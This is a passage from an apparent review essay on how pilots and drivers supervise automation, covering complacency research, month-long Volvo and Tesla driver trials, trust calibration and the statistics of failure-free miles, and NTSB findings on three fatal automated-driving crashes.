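Laboratory studies can avoid this circularity because an experimenter can ask people how much they trust a system and record where they look before finding out whether they catch the next failure. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Parasuraman tracked the eyes of air traffic controllers who had an aid to warn them when aircraft were on course to come too close. Controllers who missed a conflict that the aid had failed to flag had been looking at the radar less than those who caught it.

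Dekker and Hollnagel's criticism still applies to many accident reports, because investigators rarely know where a crew was looking or how much the crew trusted the autopilot. Moray and Inagaki's objection also still holds. Eye tracking can show that people look less, but judging that they look too little requires a standard such as the one above.

### What incident reports and pilots say

Incident reports give some support to the idea that competing tasks are the main problem. Gawron cites a 1996 study by Debra Jones and Mica Endsley of 143 incidents from the NASA reporting system, in which failure to monitor was the main kind of error. They found that pilots most often failed to monitor because another task distracted them. Over-reliance on automation was a separate, less common reason.

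Gawron illustrates distraction with the 1972 crash of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami. The crew was preoccupied with a landing-gear light and did not notice that the autopilot had stopped holding altitude. About 100 people died.

An inattentive crew can get into danger even when the automation works as designed. Wood gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed at Bangalore, where the automation did what its designers intended but not what the pilots expected, and they realised too late to recover. Wood reviewed two years of British incident reports, interviewed training staff and regulators, and found much evidence that crews were becoming dependent on automation. He called the work preliminary and warned that it contained few analytical findings. In 2013 a working group of American regulators and industry experts also concluded, from accidents, incidents and observations of normal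 flights, that pilots sometimes rely too much on automated systems and may be reluctant to intervene.

Incident reports cover flights on which something went wrong. They leave out flights where a crew monitored just as badly but nothing happened, and flights where a pilot caught the problem and didn't think it worth mentioning. So they can show that complacency contributes to accidents, but not how common it is or whether it grows with experience.

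Bhana tried to reach ordinary pilots with an online survey at a major American airline. He recruited volunteers through posters and a union e-mail, and 273 pilots, about 4.5% of the airline's total, completed it. He based his questions on 562 incident reports and asked pilots how often they failed to do things like cross-check a route or monitor the automation.

Pilots who called themselves bored reported more of this behaviour, but the correlation was only about 0.3, so boredom accounted for roughly a tenth of the variation between pilots. Fifty-five percent of the pilots thought they were more likely to encounter an abnormal event, such as an unstable approach to landing, when supervising the automation than when flying by hand. This is their impression, not a measurement of risk, but it suggests that many pilots know supervision is difficult.

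Pilots also have time during cruise for tasks they choose themselves. Almost all of them said they chatted to pass the time, 85% mentioned reading, and 64.5% did logic puzzles. These activities compete for pilots' attention, as the assigned tasks did in the 1993 experiments.

But the pilots seem to have learned calibrated trust in automation from long experience. Over three quarters of them had flown their type of aircraft for more than two years. *Trust but Verify* (Bhana, 2010), an article on the same survey, quotes one as saying, "I use automation but I don't trust it." Others assume that the autopilot will fail to level off at the chosen altitude, treat it like a student pilot, or say each change of mode aloud so that the other pilot checks it too. They watched most closely when the autopilot was changing modes, because they had seen it go wrong then.

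The pilots also said they often chose not to use the automation. About 85% said they flew by hand as much as weather and fatigue allowed. Bhana reports that of the 245 who gave an altitude for switching on the autopilot after take-off, about half chose 18,000 feet and most of the rest chose a higher altitude.

These answers are probably too favorable. One respondent, a senior pilot who checks the performance of others, wrote that most of the pilots he flew with didn't back up the automation with raw data from the instruments, and described "an unwarranted trust in the automation". Another said that too many of his co-pilots used it "way too much". Both accounts are hard to reconcile with 85% of the airline's pilots flying by hand whenever they could. Pilots who volunteer for a survey on complacency are probably more conscientious than the rest, and people tend to notice bad habits in others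 before they notice their own.

### Which flying skills fade

Pilots who supervise automation also have to be able to take over from it. Of the 105 pilots who wrote general comments on automation in Bhana's survey, a third called the loss of traditional flying skills a significant problem. Wood heard the same concern from people in the industry, and reported that pilots consistently described a decline that depended on how much they used automation and whether they flew long or short routes. But nearly all this evidence came from interviews and questionnaires in which pilots described how skilled they felt, and little research had tested how well they flew.

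In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues had 16 airline pilots fly through routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator, and varied how much automation the pilots could use. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and manually controlling the aircraft were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised them.

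The pilots' thinking skills had declined more than their hand-flying skills. Without the automation, they had more frequent and more serious trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next to navigate, and recognising when an instrument had failed. Casner and colleagues suggested that keeping these skills may depend on how actively pilots follow the flight while the automation is in charge. With only 16 pilots and no test of the same people years earlier, the experiment can't show how fast any skill fades. Still, it suggests that an hour of hand-flying practice won't restore all the skills pilots lose. Pilots also need the skills that had deteriorated to notice when the automation has gone wrong.

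Supervised use can also reinforce itself through lost practice. Wood describes a worry at the Civil Aviation Authority that pilots who are out of practice become less inclined to disconnect the autopilot and fly the aircraft themselves, and so get even less practice. Such a pilot might trust the autopilot no more than he did ten years ago, but leave more to it because he trusts himself less.

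## How drivers change over weeks with partial automation

Most drivers learn to supervise partial automation by using it. How closely they watch the car and how comfortable they feel with it can change over days, weeks or months of use, a process called habituation. Unlike the vigilance decrement, habituation carries over from one drive to the next, so it is the kind of change that the on-ramp hypothesis requires.

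Researchers study habituation by lending people cars with cameras inside and recording the drivers for about a month. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a non-profit research organisation in the United States, has run several of these trials with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

### Ten drivers and a Volvo

In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) gave ten volunteers a Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car had Pilot Assist, a partial automation system that drivers are meant to use with their hands on the wheel. The longer the volunteers used it, the more likely they were to take both hands off the wheel or handle a phone.

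The researchers compared odds, meaning the time a driver spends doing something divided by the time he spends not doing it. *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by largely the same team, gives corrected figures. In the last two weeks, the odds that a driver had both hands off the wheel were about 17 times as high with Pilot Assist as in manual driving, and the odds that he was handling a phone were about three times as high.

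In *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020), IIHS first reported that drivers were more than 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. After the researchers found errors in their video coding, IIHS changed the figure to 17 times as likely "as they were at the beginning of the study". In the follow-up, however, 17 is the comparison with manual driving, and the comparison with the first two weeks gives about 10.

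Both figures are based on very little driving. In the footage that the researchers analysed, the ten volunteers used Pilot Assist for a combined total of about an hour in the last two weeks. They had both hands off the wheel for 6.2% of that time, which is less than four minutes, spread over about 20 episodes. The figure of 17 has a 95% confidence interval of 3 to 88. The direction of the change is therefore fairly clear, but its size is very uncertain.

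The drivers were also careful at first. In the first two weeks, they spent 5.7% of their Pilot Assist time on tasks that took their hands and eyes, such as eating, grooming or using a phone, compared with 12.1% of their manual driving time. In the last two weeks, the figures were 18.8% and 16.8%. Much of the change was therefore initial caution wearing off, and the drivers ended up only slightly more distracted overall with Pilot Assist than in manual driving.

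### Repeating the trial

The follow-up added 19 drivers to the original ten. Volvo had meanwhile updated the cars' software twice. The second ten drivers had a version that kept steering in places where the old one stopped, such as curves and tunnels. The last nine also had more insistent warnings to hold the wheel. The researchers chose those nine because they regularly drove on highways, and gave them training that emphasised the system's benefits.

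The table gives the share of time that each group spent on distracting tasks.

| Drivers | Hours with Pilot Assist | Weeks 1–2, manual | Weeks 1–2, Pilot Assist | Weeks 3–4, manual | Weeks 3–4, Pilot Assist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ten | 2.6 | 12.1% | 5.7% | 16.8% | 18.8% |
| Second ten | 3.0 | 12.8% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 24.7% |
| Nine regular highway drivers | 25.9 | 15.2% | 31.8% | 18.7% | 33.7% |

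The second ten drivers also became more distracted with Pilot Assist, but they almost never took both hands off the wheel. In the last two weeks, they ate and groomed themselves while using the system but didn't handle a phone at all. They used it for only 0.6 hours in those weeks, so a single long meal could account for a large part of the increase in distraction.

The nine highway drivers, who supplied most of the Pilot Assist footage, showed no clear increase in distraction over time. From the start, they were distracted for about a third of their time with Pilot Assist, roughly twice as much as when driving manually.

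This may not be evidence against gradual habituation, because the drivers may simply have adapted quickly. They averaged two hours each with Pilot Assist in the first two weeks, while the original ten averaged about 15 minutes each in the whole month. If people adapt after a certain amount of use, the nine could have finished adapting within days, and a two-week average would not show it. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that frequent driving on roads where the system works well may lead people to multitask sooner. The training or the software could also explain the difference.

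The apparent increase among the first 20 drivers is also harder to interpret because people used automation less in the second half of the month. The researchers thought some drivers had tried Pilot Assist cautiously, decided against it and stopped. If careful drivers stop using a system, the average user becomes less careful, even if no individual has changed. If the researchers were right, supervised use also made some people want less automation.

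Some of the change had nothing to do with automation. The original ten drivers and the nine highway drivers also became more distracted in manual driving over the month, perhaps because they got used to the car or forgot about the cameras. Among the original ten, the odds of distraction rose by about 40% in manual driving and roughly tripled with Pilot Assist, although the Pilot Assist estimate fell just short of statistical significance.

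### How drivers learn an attention reminder

Because drivers look away, most partial automation systems have attention reminders, which are alerts to look at the road or touch the wheel. Some end in a lockout, which stops the driver from using the system for a while. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) studied how people respond to these reminders over time. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour of training on the road. They drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and set off 3,858 alerts.

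Autopilot at that time judged attention only by whether the driver was turning the wheel slightly. A hand resting on the wheel often wasn't enough. If the sensor felt nothing for long enough, the car went through a fixed sequence:

1. A small icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen, with a written instruction and a flashing blue light. There was no sound. This stage lasted up to about 15 seconds.
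2. The icon turned red and the car gave a short tone.
3. The car gave two short tones.
4. The car sounded a continuous tone, slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

Autopilot could also skip stages. Drivers could stop the sequence at any point by nudging the wheel or turning one of its small dials, and 98% of the alerts ended during the silent stage.

| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
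|---|---|---|
| Silent alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Average length of a silent alert | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |
| Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |

By the fourth week, drivers got silent alerts more often, about every three miles instead of every four. But they let an alert escalate less often, once in nearly 700 miles, compared with about once every 240 miles at first.

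The drivers seem to have learned how to make the sensor detect a hand already on the wheel. Alerts that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 per 1,000 miles in the first week to 140 in the fourth, a rough count that combines the alert rates with the share of alerts that began this way. They also seem to have learned that the silent alert carried no penalty. Alerts that began with both hands off the wheel rose from about 50 per 1,000 miles to about 190. A driver could let go, wait for the blue light, nudge the wheel and let go again.

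Their reactions support this reading. In both the first and fourth weeks, they took about 2.8 seconds to put a hand back on the wheel after an alert began. But in the fourth week, they took their hands off again about a second sooner after it ended. In the seconds around each silent alert, the share of time they spent looking away from the road also rose by nine percentage points from the first week, as did the share they spent doing things unrelated to driving.

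Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them for 12. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on in the same trip, two of them within two seconds at least once. Even the driver with 12 lockouts responded faster as the month went on. Most people in the trial were never locked out, perhaps because they found the threat of losing the system worse than the alerts. Mueller and colleagues cite a survey in which many regular users of partial automation called attention reminders only mildly annoying but disliked lockouts much more.

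So the reminders did teach drivers to avoid long lapses in attention, but it is harder to say whether the drivers became safer. IIHS points out in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) that longer lapses are more dangerous than short ones, but at some point short lapses become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little. The drivers were also timing their behaviour by the alarm, but the danger depends on how quickly the car can get into trouble, and a drifting car can leave its lane well before a 15-second silent alert runs out.

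The alert also drew drivers' eyes off the road. They looked at the road 77% of the time just before a silent alert but only 56% of the time during it, because they were looking at the screen.

The researchers coded behaviour only during the alerts and for ten seconds before and after them, so the trial can't show how much drivers watched the road over a whole trip. Many of the early alerts went to drivers who were holding the wheel properly, while more of the later ones went to drivers who had let go. That shift may account for some of the increase in looking away.

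### Whether the change is sudden or gradual

Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), in *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, asked whether drivers disengage because Autopilot has been on for a long time. They recorded where 16 Tesla owners looked and how they held the wheel in free-flowing highway traffic. Engagement dropped as soon as the drivers switched Autopilot on, rather than declining slowly as it would with a vigilance decrement.

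This does not rule out habituation, because the drivers owned their cars and may already have been used to Autopilot. A driver who learned over several months that he can look away when Autopilot is on will do so as soon as he switches it on, but so will a driver who would have done it on his first day. The study shows that drivers treat switching on the system as permission to relax, but it does not show when they started doing so.

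Another team recorded 16 Tesla owners, all daily Autopilot users, for three days each. Their glances away from the road were roughly like those of people tuning a radio while driving manually, though much more varied. Where they looked was unrelated to whether their hands were on the wheel. The largest changes in the Volvo and Tesla trials were in what drivers did with their hands, so those changes don't necessarily mean that drivers stopped watching the road.

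In a study of Cadillac's Super Cruise, which allows hands-free driving, when the system gave up control, drivers took about 2.4 seconds to take over if their hands were off the wheel and 1.8 seconds if at least one was on it. At 70 miles an hour, a car travels about 19 metres in the extra 0.6 seconds.

Researchers at the University of Utah, working with the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, measured mental effort instead of glances. They recorded drivers' brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG) and gave them a detection task that timed their responses to a simple signal. Slower responses mean that driving is using more of their attention. The researchers tested the same people on the same interstate highways before and after about six weeks of ordinary use.

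According to Reagan and colleagues' follow-up, drivers who were new to the system had about the same workload with automation as in manual driving. After six weeks, their workload was higher with automation than in manual driving. Practice lowered the effort of using the automation, but only on the simpler interstate.

That is almost the opposite of what the Volvo trial suggests. If drivers were relaxing into inattention, supervising should have taken less effort than driving. The results probably differ partly because the Utah drivers were on test drives, where they presumably tried to supervise properly, while the Volvo drivers were commuting and could do other things, such as eat breakfast. Together, the results suggest that supervising stays demanding after weeks of practice and that many people stop doing it when nobody has asked them to try. Reagan and colleagues suspect that familiarity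 with the road also matters, since regular highway drivers may have more attention to spare.

The evidence also suggests that most of the change comes early. In the Tesla trial, the weekly rate of silent alerts rose from 262 per 1,000 miles to 284, then 328, then 331, nearly levelling off by the third week. Mueller and colleagues caution that they can't tell without longer observation whether the fourth week reflects settled habits. But if drivers do settle within their first few hours or weeks, several more years of supervised use would not make them much less attentive.

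### Drivers who see the car fail

What happens while people use a system may matter more than how long they use it. Researchers in Munich tested this in 2024 by having 45 people each make five 25-minute drives through a simulated city, a day or two apart. The car steered and controlled its speed. Drivers could take their hands off the wheel, but the car tracked their eyes and warned them if they looked away for more than five seconds, or for ten seconds out of any thirty.

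For 22 of the drivers, the car handled everything until the last drive. On every drive, the other 23 faced five situations the car couldn't handle, such as a difficult left turn or heavy rain. Each time, the car alerted them and gave them four seconds to take over.

Near the end of the fifth drive, the car failed without warning. It did not respond to a sign for a lower speed limit and kept driving towards a roadworks barrier while its display showed that everything was normal.

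| | No limits before the failure | Limits on every drive |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 22 | 23 |
| Stepped in only after passing the sign | 19 | 15 |
| Of those, came within 1.5 seconds of hitting the barrier | 8 | 4 |
| Collided | 2 | 1 |

Drivers who had encountered the system's limits reacted significantly sooner. They also trusted the car less, checked the instrument display more often, and seemed to take fewer long looks away from the road, although the researchers did not test that last difference statistically.

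Experience with the limits seems to have changed how ready drivers were to act. It did not make them watch the road more overall. Drivers in both groups looked away about 20% of the time on every drive, probably because the eye-tracking warnings kept them from looking away more. The groups took part in different seasons and the researchers did not assign people to them at random, so other differences between the groups might have contributed to the change in readiness.

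People whose job is to supervise unreliable cars seem to adapt in the same direction. *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera, 2026) describes interviews with 26 safety drivers, who sit in test vehicles to catch the cars' mistakes. The drivers had learned to steer or brake before the car went wrong and to take over early, and they traded tips about its weaknesses.

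This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's account of learned carelessness, and the Munich trial suggests that it may develop quickly. After only four uneventful drives, less than two hours in all, two of the 22 drivers with the smoother car hit a large, visible barrier.

### Whether the car or the owner makes the difference

In an IIHS survey of people who regularly use partial automation, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of people who use Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

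IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* suggests that design and marketing contributed to the gap. Television commercials for Super Cruise showed drivers clapping along to a song, and the name Autopilot brings airliners to mind. Super Cruise users were also the most likely, and ProPILOT Assist users the least likely, to say that an activity they considered unsafe in ordinary driving was safe with the system on.

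But these drivers chose their own cars. Someone who wants a car that drives itself may well choose a Tesla or a Cadillac with Super Cruise, while someone who buys a Nissan might never have thought about it. The survey also questioned drivers only once, so it can't show whether Super Cruise owners became comfortable by using the system or were already comfortable when they bought the car. And because it covered regular users, it missed people who had tried a system and given up on it.

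A second IIHS survey gives somewhat more support to the idea that a system's design affects how drivers behave. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off, and others don't. In *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, IIHS reports that people whose cars allow these corrections were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free at tense moments. Most of the others wrongly believed that their cars allowed corrections too, so the difference probably doesn't come from what people know about their cars. They could have learned to leave the wheel alone because steering shuts the system off. The difference could still come from who buys which car.

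The 14 Tesla drivers in the lending trials had the same model and training, but their alert counts varied widely, with a mean of 276 and a standard deviation of 381. One of them triggered the lockout 12 times, while a careful driver who never triggers it is unaffected.

Drivers also differ in why they misuse partial automation. Nordhoff and others interviewed 103 people who used Tesla's Autopilot or the beta version of its Full Self-Driving, in research discussed by Mukherjee and colleagues. The interviewees said the hands-on-wheel check was easy to cheat or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules, while others used the system where it was unsafe because they were inexperienced or didn't know its limits. The interviews can't show how common either group is.

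Explaining the system's limits better might help inexperienced drivers, but a driver who has worked out how to fool a steering sensor already knows he is supposed to hold the wheel. He may overrate the car, or he may think the rule is a nuisance. Mukherjee and colleagues put most of the responsibility on companies and regulators, who give drivers a supervisor's legal duties without the training or information to carry them out. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it doesn't explain why drivers with the same car and training behave so differently.

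A trial that randomly assigned drivers to different systems would separate the effects of the systems from differences between the people who own them. Until someone runs one, the safest conclusion is that design changes how most drivers behave, but a few will misuse almost any system that lets them.

### Small trials of older cars

The month-long trials had 10, 10, 9 and 14 participants. Twelve of the 14 Tesla drivers were men, as were 18 of the 29 Volvo drivers, all of whom had at least some college education. Participants were volunteers who knew that cameras were recording them, which probably made them more careful. Night-time footage and sunglasses made many glances impossible to code. The researchers could see where the driver was looking in only five of the 16 lockouts.

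The drivers were also new to the car. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge they can't separate the effects of getting used to Autopilot from those of getting used to a Tesla, whose only display is a large touchscreen in the middle of the dashboard.

The technology has also changed since these studies. The Volvo footage dates from 2016 to 2019, and the Tesla software from 2021 and 2022, when Autopilot did not yet use the camera inside the car to monitor the driver. Newer systems increasingly watch the driver's eyes, and United Nations rules adopted in 2024 require this for new approvals in countries that apply them. Drivers can easily satisfy a steering sensor without looking up, so they may adapt less badly to a system that checks their gaze. However, the Munich simulator had such a system, and drivers still reacted late.

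In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do*, IIHS rated the safeguards poor on both cars from its trials, the Tesla Model 3 and the Volvo S90. Only one system, on a Lexus, earned an acceptable rating. *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, which reports the survey of Super Cruise, Autopilot and ProPILOT Assist users, notes that monitoring a driver is only as useful as the safeguards it triggers.

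The *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions*, a project of NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, was larger, with 120 drivers and ten cars, but each driver had a car for only four weeks. None of these studies followed anyone for longer than about eight weeks, so they can't show whether drivers watch the road less in their third year with a system than in their third month. Mueller and colleagues say that MIT is now recording Tesla owners in their own cars over longer periods.

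## When trust in a supervised system is unwarranted

The drivers in the Volvo and Tesla trials let go of the wheel more as the weeks went by. Whether they trusted their cars too much depends on how often those cars would have crashed unsupervised, which the cameras couldn't record. The second premise of the on-ramp hypothesis, that supervised use raises trust above what a system's record warrants, depends on the same rate.

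### Calibrated trust

The standard account comes from *Trust in Automation* (2004), a review by the engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach a goal "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People tend to misuse a system they trust too much, for example by texting while it drives, and to leave a good system switched off if they trust it too little.

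Lee and See added that trust can be right on average but wrong in the situations that matter. They defined "resolution" as how much a person's trust changes when the system's ability changes. A driver who feels about as confident in a car that fails every 100 miles as in one that fails every 100,000 has poor resolution. They defined "specificity" as how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust is specific relies on the steering on a clear motorway, watches it closely at roadworks, and becomes wary again after a software update, instead of trusting the car as a whole.

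People base their trust in a system on what it does, how it works and what its designers intended it for. Most car owners know almost nothing about how the software works, and they learn what it is for largely from its name and advertising. They therefore have to rely mostly on their own experience of the car's performance to correct misplaced trust.

### How trust changes after a failure

In the laboratory, experience corrects trust. Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray (1996) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with a pump they could leave on automatic control or work by hand. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automatic control seemed. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even an error that did not affect the plant's output. The distrust spread to other functions of the same pump, but not to a separate automatic component.

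The more people trusted the pump, the more they used it and the less they watched it, which fits the first premise of the on-ramp hypothesis. But their trust changed very little with experience, apart from a few notable exceptions. This suggests that time spent with a machine doesn't raise trust by itself, which is a problem for the second premise.

In a 1992 experiment with a similar plant, Lee and Moray found that trust fell when faults occurred and took several runs to recover. In 1994 they reported that people's choice between automatic and manual control depended on how their trust in the machine compared with their confidence in themselves. A driver who is nervous about motorways at night may therefore switch on a system she doesn't trust much.

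These operators had an advantage over drivers because the faults came within hours of each other and showed up on a display in front of them. If they had worked for years without seeing a fault, they would have had to judge the pump from its fault-free record.

### What a driver's own miles can justify

A clean record shows less than most people think. Suppose that a car, left to itself, would crash at a rate of p per mile. The chance that it completes n miles without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is small. To find the highest rate that a clean record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5%:

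e^(−pn) = 0.05, so pn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than one time in twenty, a result known as the rule of three. The table applies the rule to an owner who drives 13,500 miles a year, roughly the American average.

| Miles without a failure | Time to drive them | Rules out failure rates above |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 weeks | 1 in 330 miles |
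| 10,000 | 9 months | 1 in 3,300 miles |
| 100,000 | 7 years | 1 in 33,000 miles |
| 1.5 million | 111 years | 1 in 500,000 miles |

The last row uses a common benchmark for human drivers, one crash per 500,000 miles. This is close to the rate in American police records, which show about 6 million crashes a year over about 3.2 trillion miles of driving, or one per 530,000 miles. But most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so the average car has a recorded crash more often than that. Many crashes also go unreported to police, including 60% of those that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone, according to federal estimates cited by Tesla.

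Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's estimate that the average American car goes 660,164 miles between serious crashes, meaning those that set off an airbag or a similar restraint. To show that a supervised system matches that average, an owner would need to drive about 2 million miles without a serious crash, which would take 147 years. For minor collisions, which Tesla estimates happen once per 225,322 miles, it would take about 50 years. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that the same test for deaths would require 275 million miles without one.

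The choice of benchmark changes the answer a good deal, but under any benchmark one driver could not drive enough miles to reach it. A car that would crash once every 50,000 miles on average without supervision is ten times as crash-prone as the benchmark. Yet the chance that an owner drives it for 10,000 miles without seeing such a failure is e^(−0.2), or 82%, so most owners could truthfully say after that distance that the car had never needed them.

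A driver can learn from experience within months that a system is dangerous without him, but he can't learn within his lifetime that it's as safe as he is. If he has to grab the wheel three times in 10,000 miles, and doing so prevents a crash each time, his best estimate is one failure every 3,300 miles, and he already knows that the car can't drive alone.

The calculation also overstates the driver's evidence, because it assumes that every mile tests the same system on the same sort of road. A software update partly replaces the system he has been observing. Some of the Tesla owners interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) seem to have understood this, since they tested the limits of a new release or stopped using the system for a while. Even without an update, 10,000 miles of commuting on dry roads give him little evidence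 of how the system handles snow.

A driver who is watching the road can still reasonably let the car steer after 10,000 miles without a failure, because the risk of one in the next ten miles is at most about 0.3%. The same record can't justify sleeping while the car drives. Much of the trouble with supervised systems comes from drivers deciding to stop watching the road based on evidence that only justifies letting the car steer while they watch.

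### What drivers say they trust

Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2021), in *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars*, analysed an online survey of 1,137 people, about 640 of whom rated their own partially automated cars. Of those 640 or so, 89% trusted the car to keep its speed and distance, 72% trusted it to stay centred in the lane, and 70% would entrust a close relative's safety to it.

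Those figures don't show overtrust, even though they sound high, because the survey had no failure rates to compare them with. The drivers did distinguish between functions, which is the kind of specific trust that Lee and See recommended. In a second analysis of the same survey, Nordhoff, Stapel and colleagues (2023) report that drivers also rated the speed control's performance above the steering's.

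Some 88% of the drivers also said they monitored the car most of the time, 1% said they rarely watched the road, and another 1% said they slept. Few people will admit to sleeping at the wheel, even anonymously. The respondents came from Tesla charging stations, owners' clubs, online forums and Toyota's staff, and 80% were men, so the sample leans towards enthusiasts.

The second analysis also found that drivers who trusted their cars more were more willing to do other things while the car drove. Drivers mostly switched the system off because they didn't trust it or because driving was fun, and rarely when they noticed they were getting bored or sleepy. Distrust therefore limits reliance, while fatigue, a better reason to stop supervising a car, hardly does. A single survey can't show whether trust leads to multitasking or multitasking without mishap leads to trust.

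Interviews with 103 Tesla owners found both over-trust and caution within the same group. The title of Nordhoff and Hagenzieker (2024), *I will raise my hand and say 'I over-trust Autopilot'*, quotes a driver who went on to say, "I use it too liberally". They found that correctly understanding what the system could and couldn't do did not guarantee that people used it properly. Yet many of the same interviewees told Nordhoff and De Winter that they took back control before the car had done anything wrong, in bad weather, on unfamiliar roads, or at junctions they didn't expect it to handle.

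These findings are compatible, because drivers can be wary in situations where they have seen the car struggle and careless everywhere else. The interviewees, 91% of them men, came from online Tesla communities, so they had probably also heard about other people's failures, unlike the average owner.

Studies that measured trust before and after use have found changes in opposite directions. Francesco Walker and colleagues (2018) found that people trusted partially automated cars less after driving one on the road, and that their trust then better matched what the cars could do. Barbara Metz and colleagues (2021) found that trust rose as people gained experience with automated driving functions, and that people spent more time on other tasks and less time attending to the road ahead.

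The drivers' experiences may explain much of the difference. In 2017 Murat Dikmen and Catherine Burns found that Tesla owners who had experienced unexpected behaviour from Autopilot trusted it less, much as Muir and Moray's operators did with their pump. If so, supervised use raises trust in a system that runs smoothly and lowers it in one that often makes small mistakes. As carmakers fix the frequent small failures, fewer owners will have experiences that lower their trust, even if rare serious failures remain.

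### Trust that comes before the first drive

The best experiment on the sources of unwarranted trust suggests that some of it exists before people use the system. For the AAA Foundation's *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (2020), Jeremiah Singer and James Jenness recruited 90 drivers who had never driven a partially automated car and had them all drive a Cadillac with Super Cruise. Half were told the system was called "AutonoDrive" and received training that stressed its abilities and convenience, while the other half were told it was called "DriveAssist" and received training that stressed its limits and the driver's responsibility. Both versions were accurate and included all the important safety information.

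The AutonoDrive group was significantly more likely to believe that the car would respond to a construction worker standing in the road or a vehicle drifting in from the side, although their training materials had explicitly said it would not. They were also more willing to talk on a phone while using the system.

All participants then drove the car about 31 miles on a divided highway, with a researcher in the passenger seat. The AutonoDrive drivers spent more time with their hands off the wheel and their feet away from the pedals. When the system unexpectedly disengaged, they were more likely to take five seconds or longer to respond. After the drive, many differences in belief remained, and some had grown.

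The arithmetic above can explain that last result. No construction worker stepped into the road, so the drivers learned nothing about what the car would do if one had. They did learn that the car was pleasant and steered well, and may have taken that as support for their other beliefs about it.

This result counts against the simplest version of the second premise, in which careful people become overtrusting by using the system, because the wording of a training session produced much of the overtrust before the car moved. But it supports a weaker version, in which smooth use fails to remove a mistaken belief and sometimes strengthens it. Because the researchers assigned the descriptions, the result doesn't depend on who chooses to buy which car, as the owner surveys do, but it covers only one short drive.

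### Three fatal crashes

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has examined what supervisors were doing in fatal crashes of supervised cars, using vehicle logs, phone records and, in one case, a camera pointed at the supervisor.

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Tesla Model S drove into the side of a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on, and neither it nor Brown braked. In the 37 minutes of the trip that Brown used Autopilot, the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver for failing to give way and Brown for not paying attention because he relied too much on the automation. It also faulted Autopilot's design, which let him disengage from driving for long stretches and use the system in ways that Tesla's guidance warned against.

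Brown was an enthusiast with plenty of experience of the car. The month before, he had posted a video that, he said, showed Autopilot saving him from a collision with a truck. He therefore had direct evidence that the system could handle a dangerous truck, and no reason to think that a white trailer across the road was a different problem. His trust was probably reasonable given what he had seen, but it was misplaced when he met the trailer.

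Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died on 23 March 2018 when his Tesla Model X steered out of its lane and into a concrete barrier in Mountain View, California. According to Electrek's *Former Uber self-driving chief crashes his Tesla on FSD, exposes supervision problem*, he didn't touch the wheel in the six seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that the car steered towards the barrier because of Autopilot's limitations, and that Huang didn't respond because he relied too much on Autopilot and was distracted, probably by a game on his phone. It also found that Tesla's ineffective monitoring of drivers contributed to the crash.

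Huang's case fits the learning account badly. His family said he had complained that the car steered towards that same barrier, and data from earlier trips showed him correcting it there. He had seen the failure at that spot and still wasn't watching. Nordhoff and Hagenzieker found the same thing in their interviews, so better information about a system's limits won't protect every driver. In 2017 the NTSB asked six carmakers to find better ways of detecting inattention, and by 2020 only Tesla had not replied.

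In the remaining case, the supervisor was an employee, the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg on 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Electrek, the sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, and the driver looked up with less than a second left. Cabin video showed that the driver had spent about a third of the trip looking down, and the NTSB found that her phone had distracted her throughout. Uber had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's computer was driving, and that computer did not alert the driver until about 0.2 seconds before impact.

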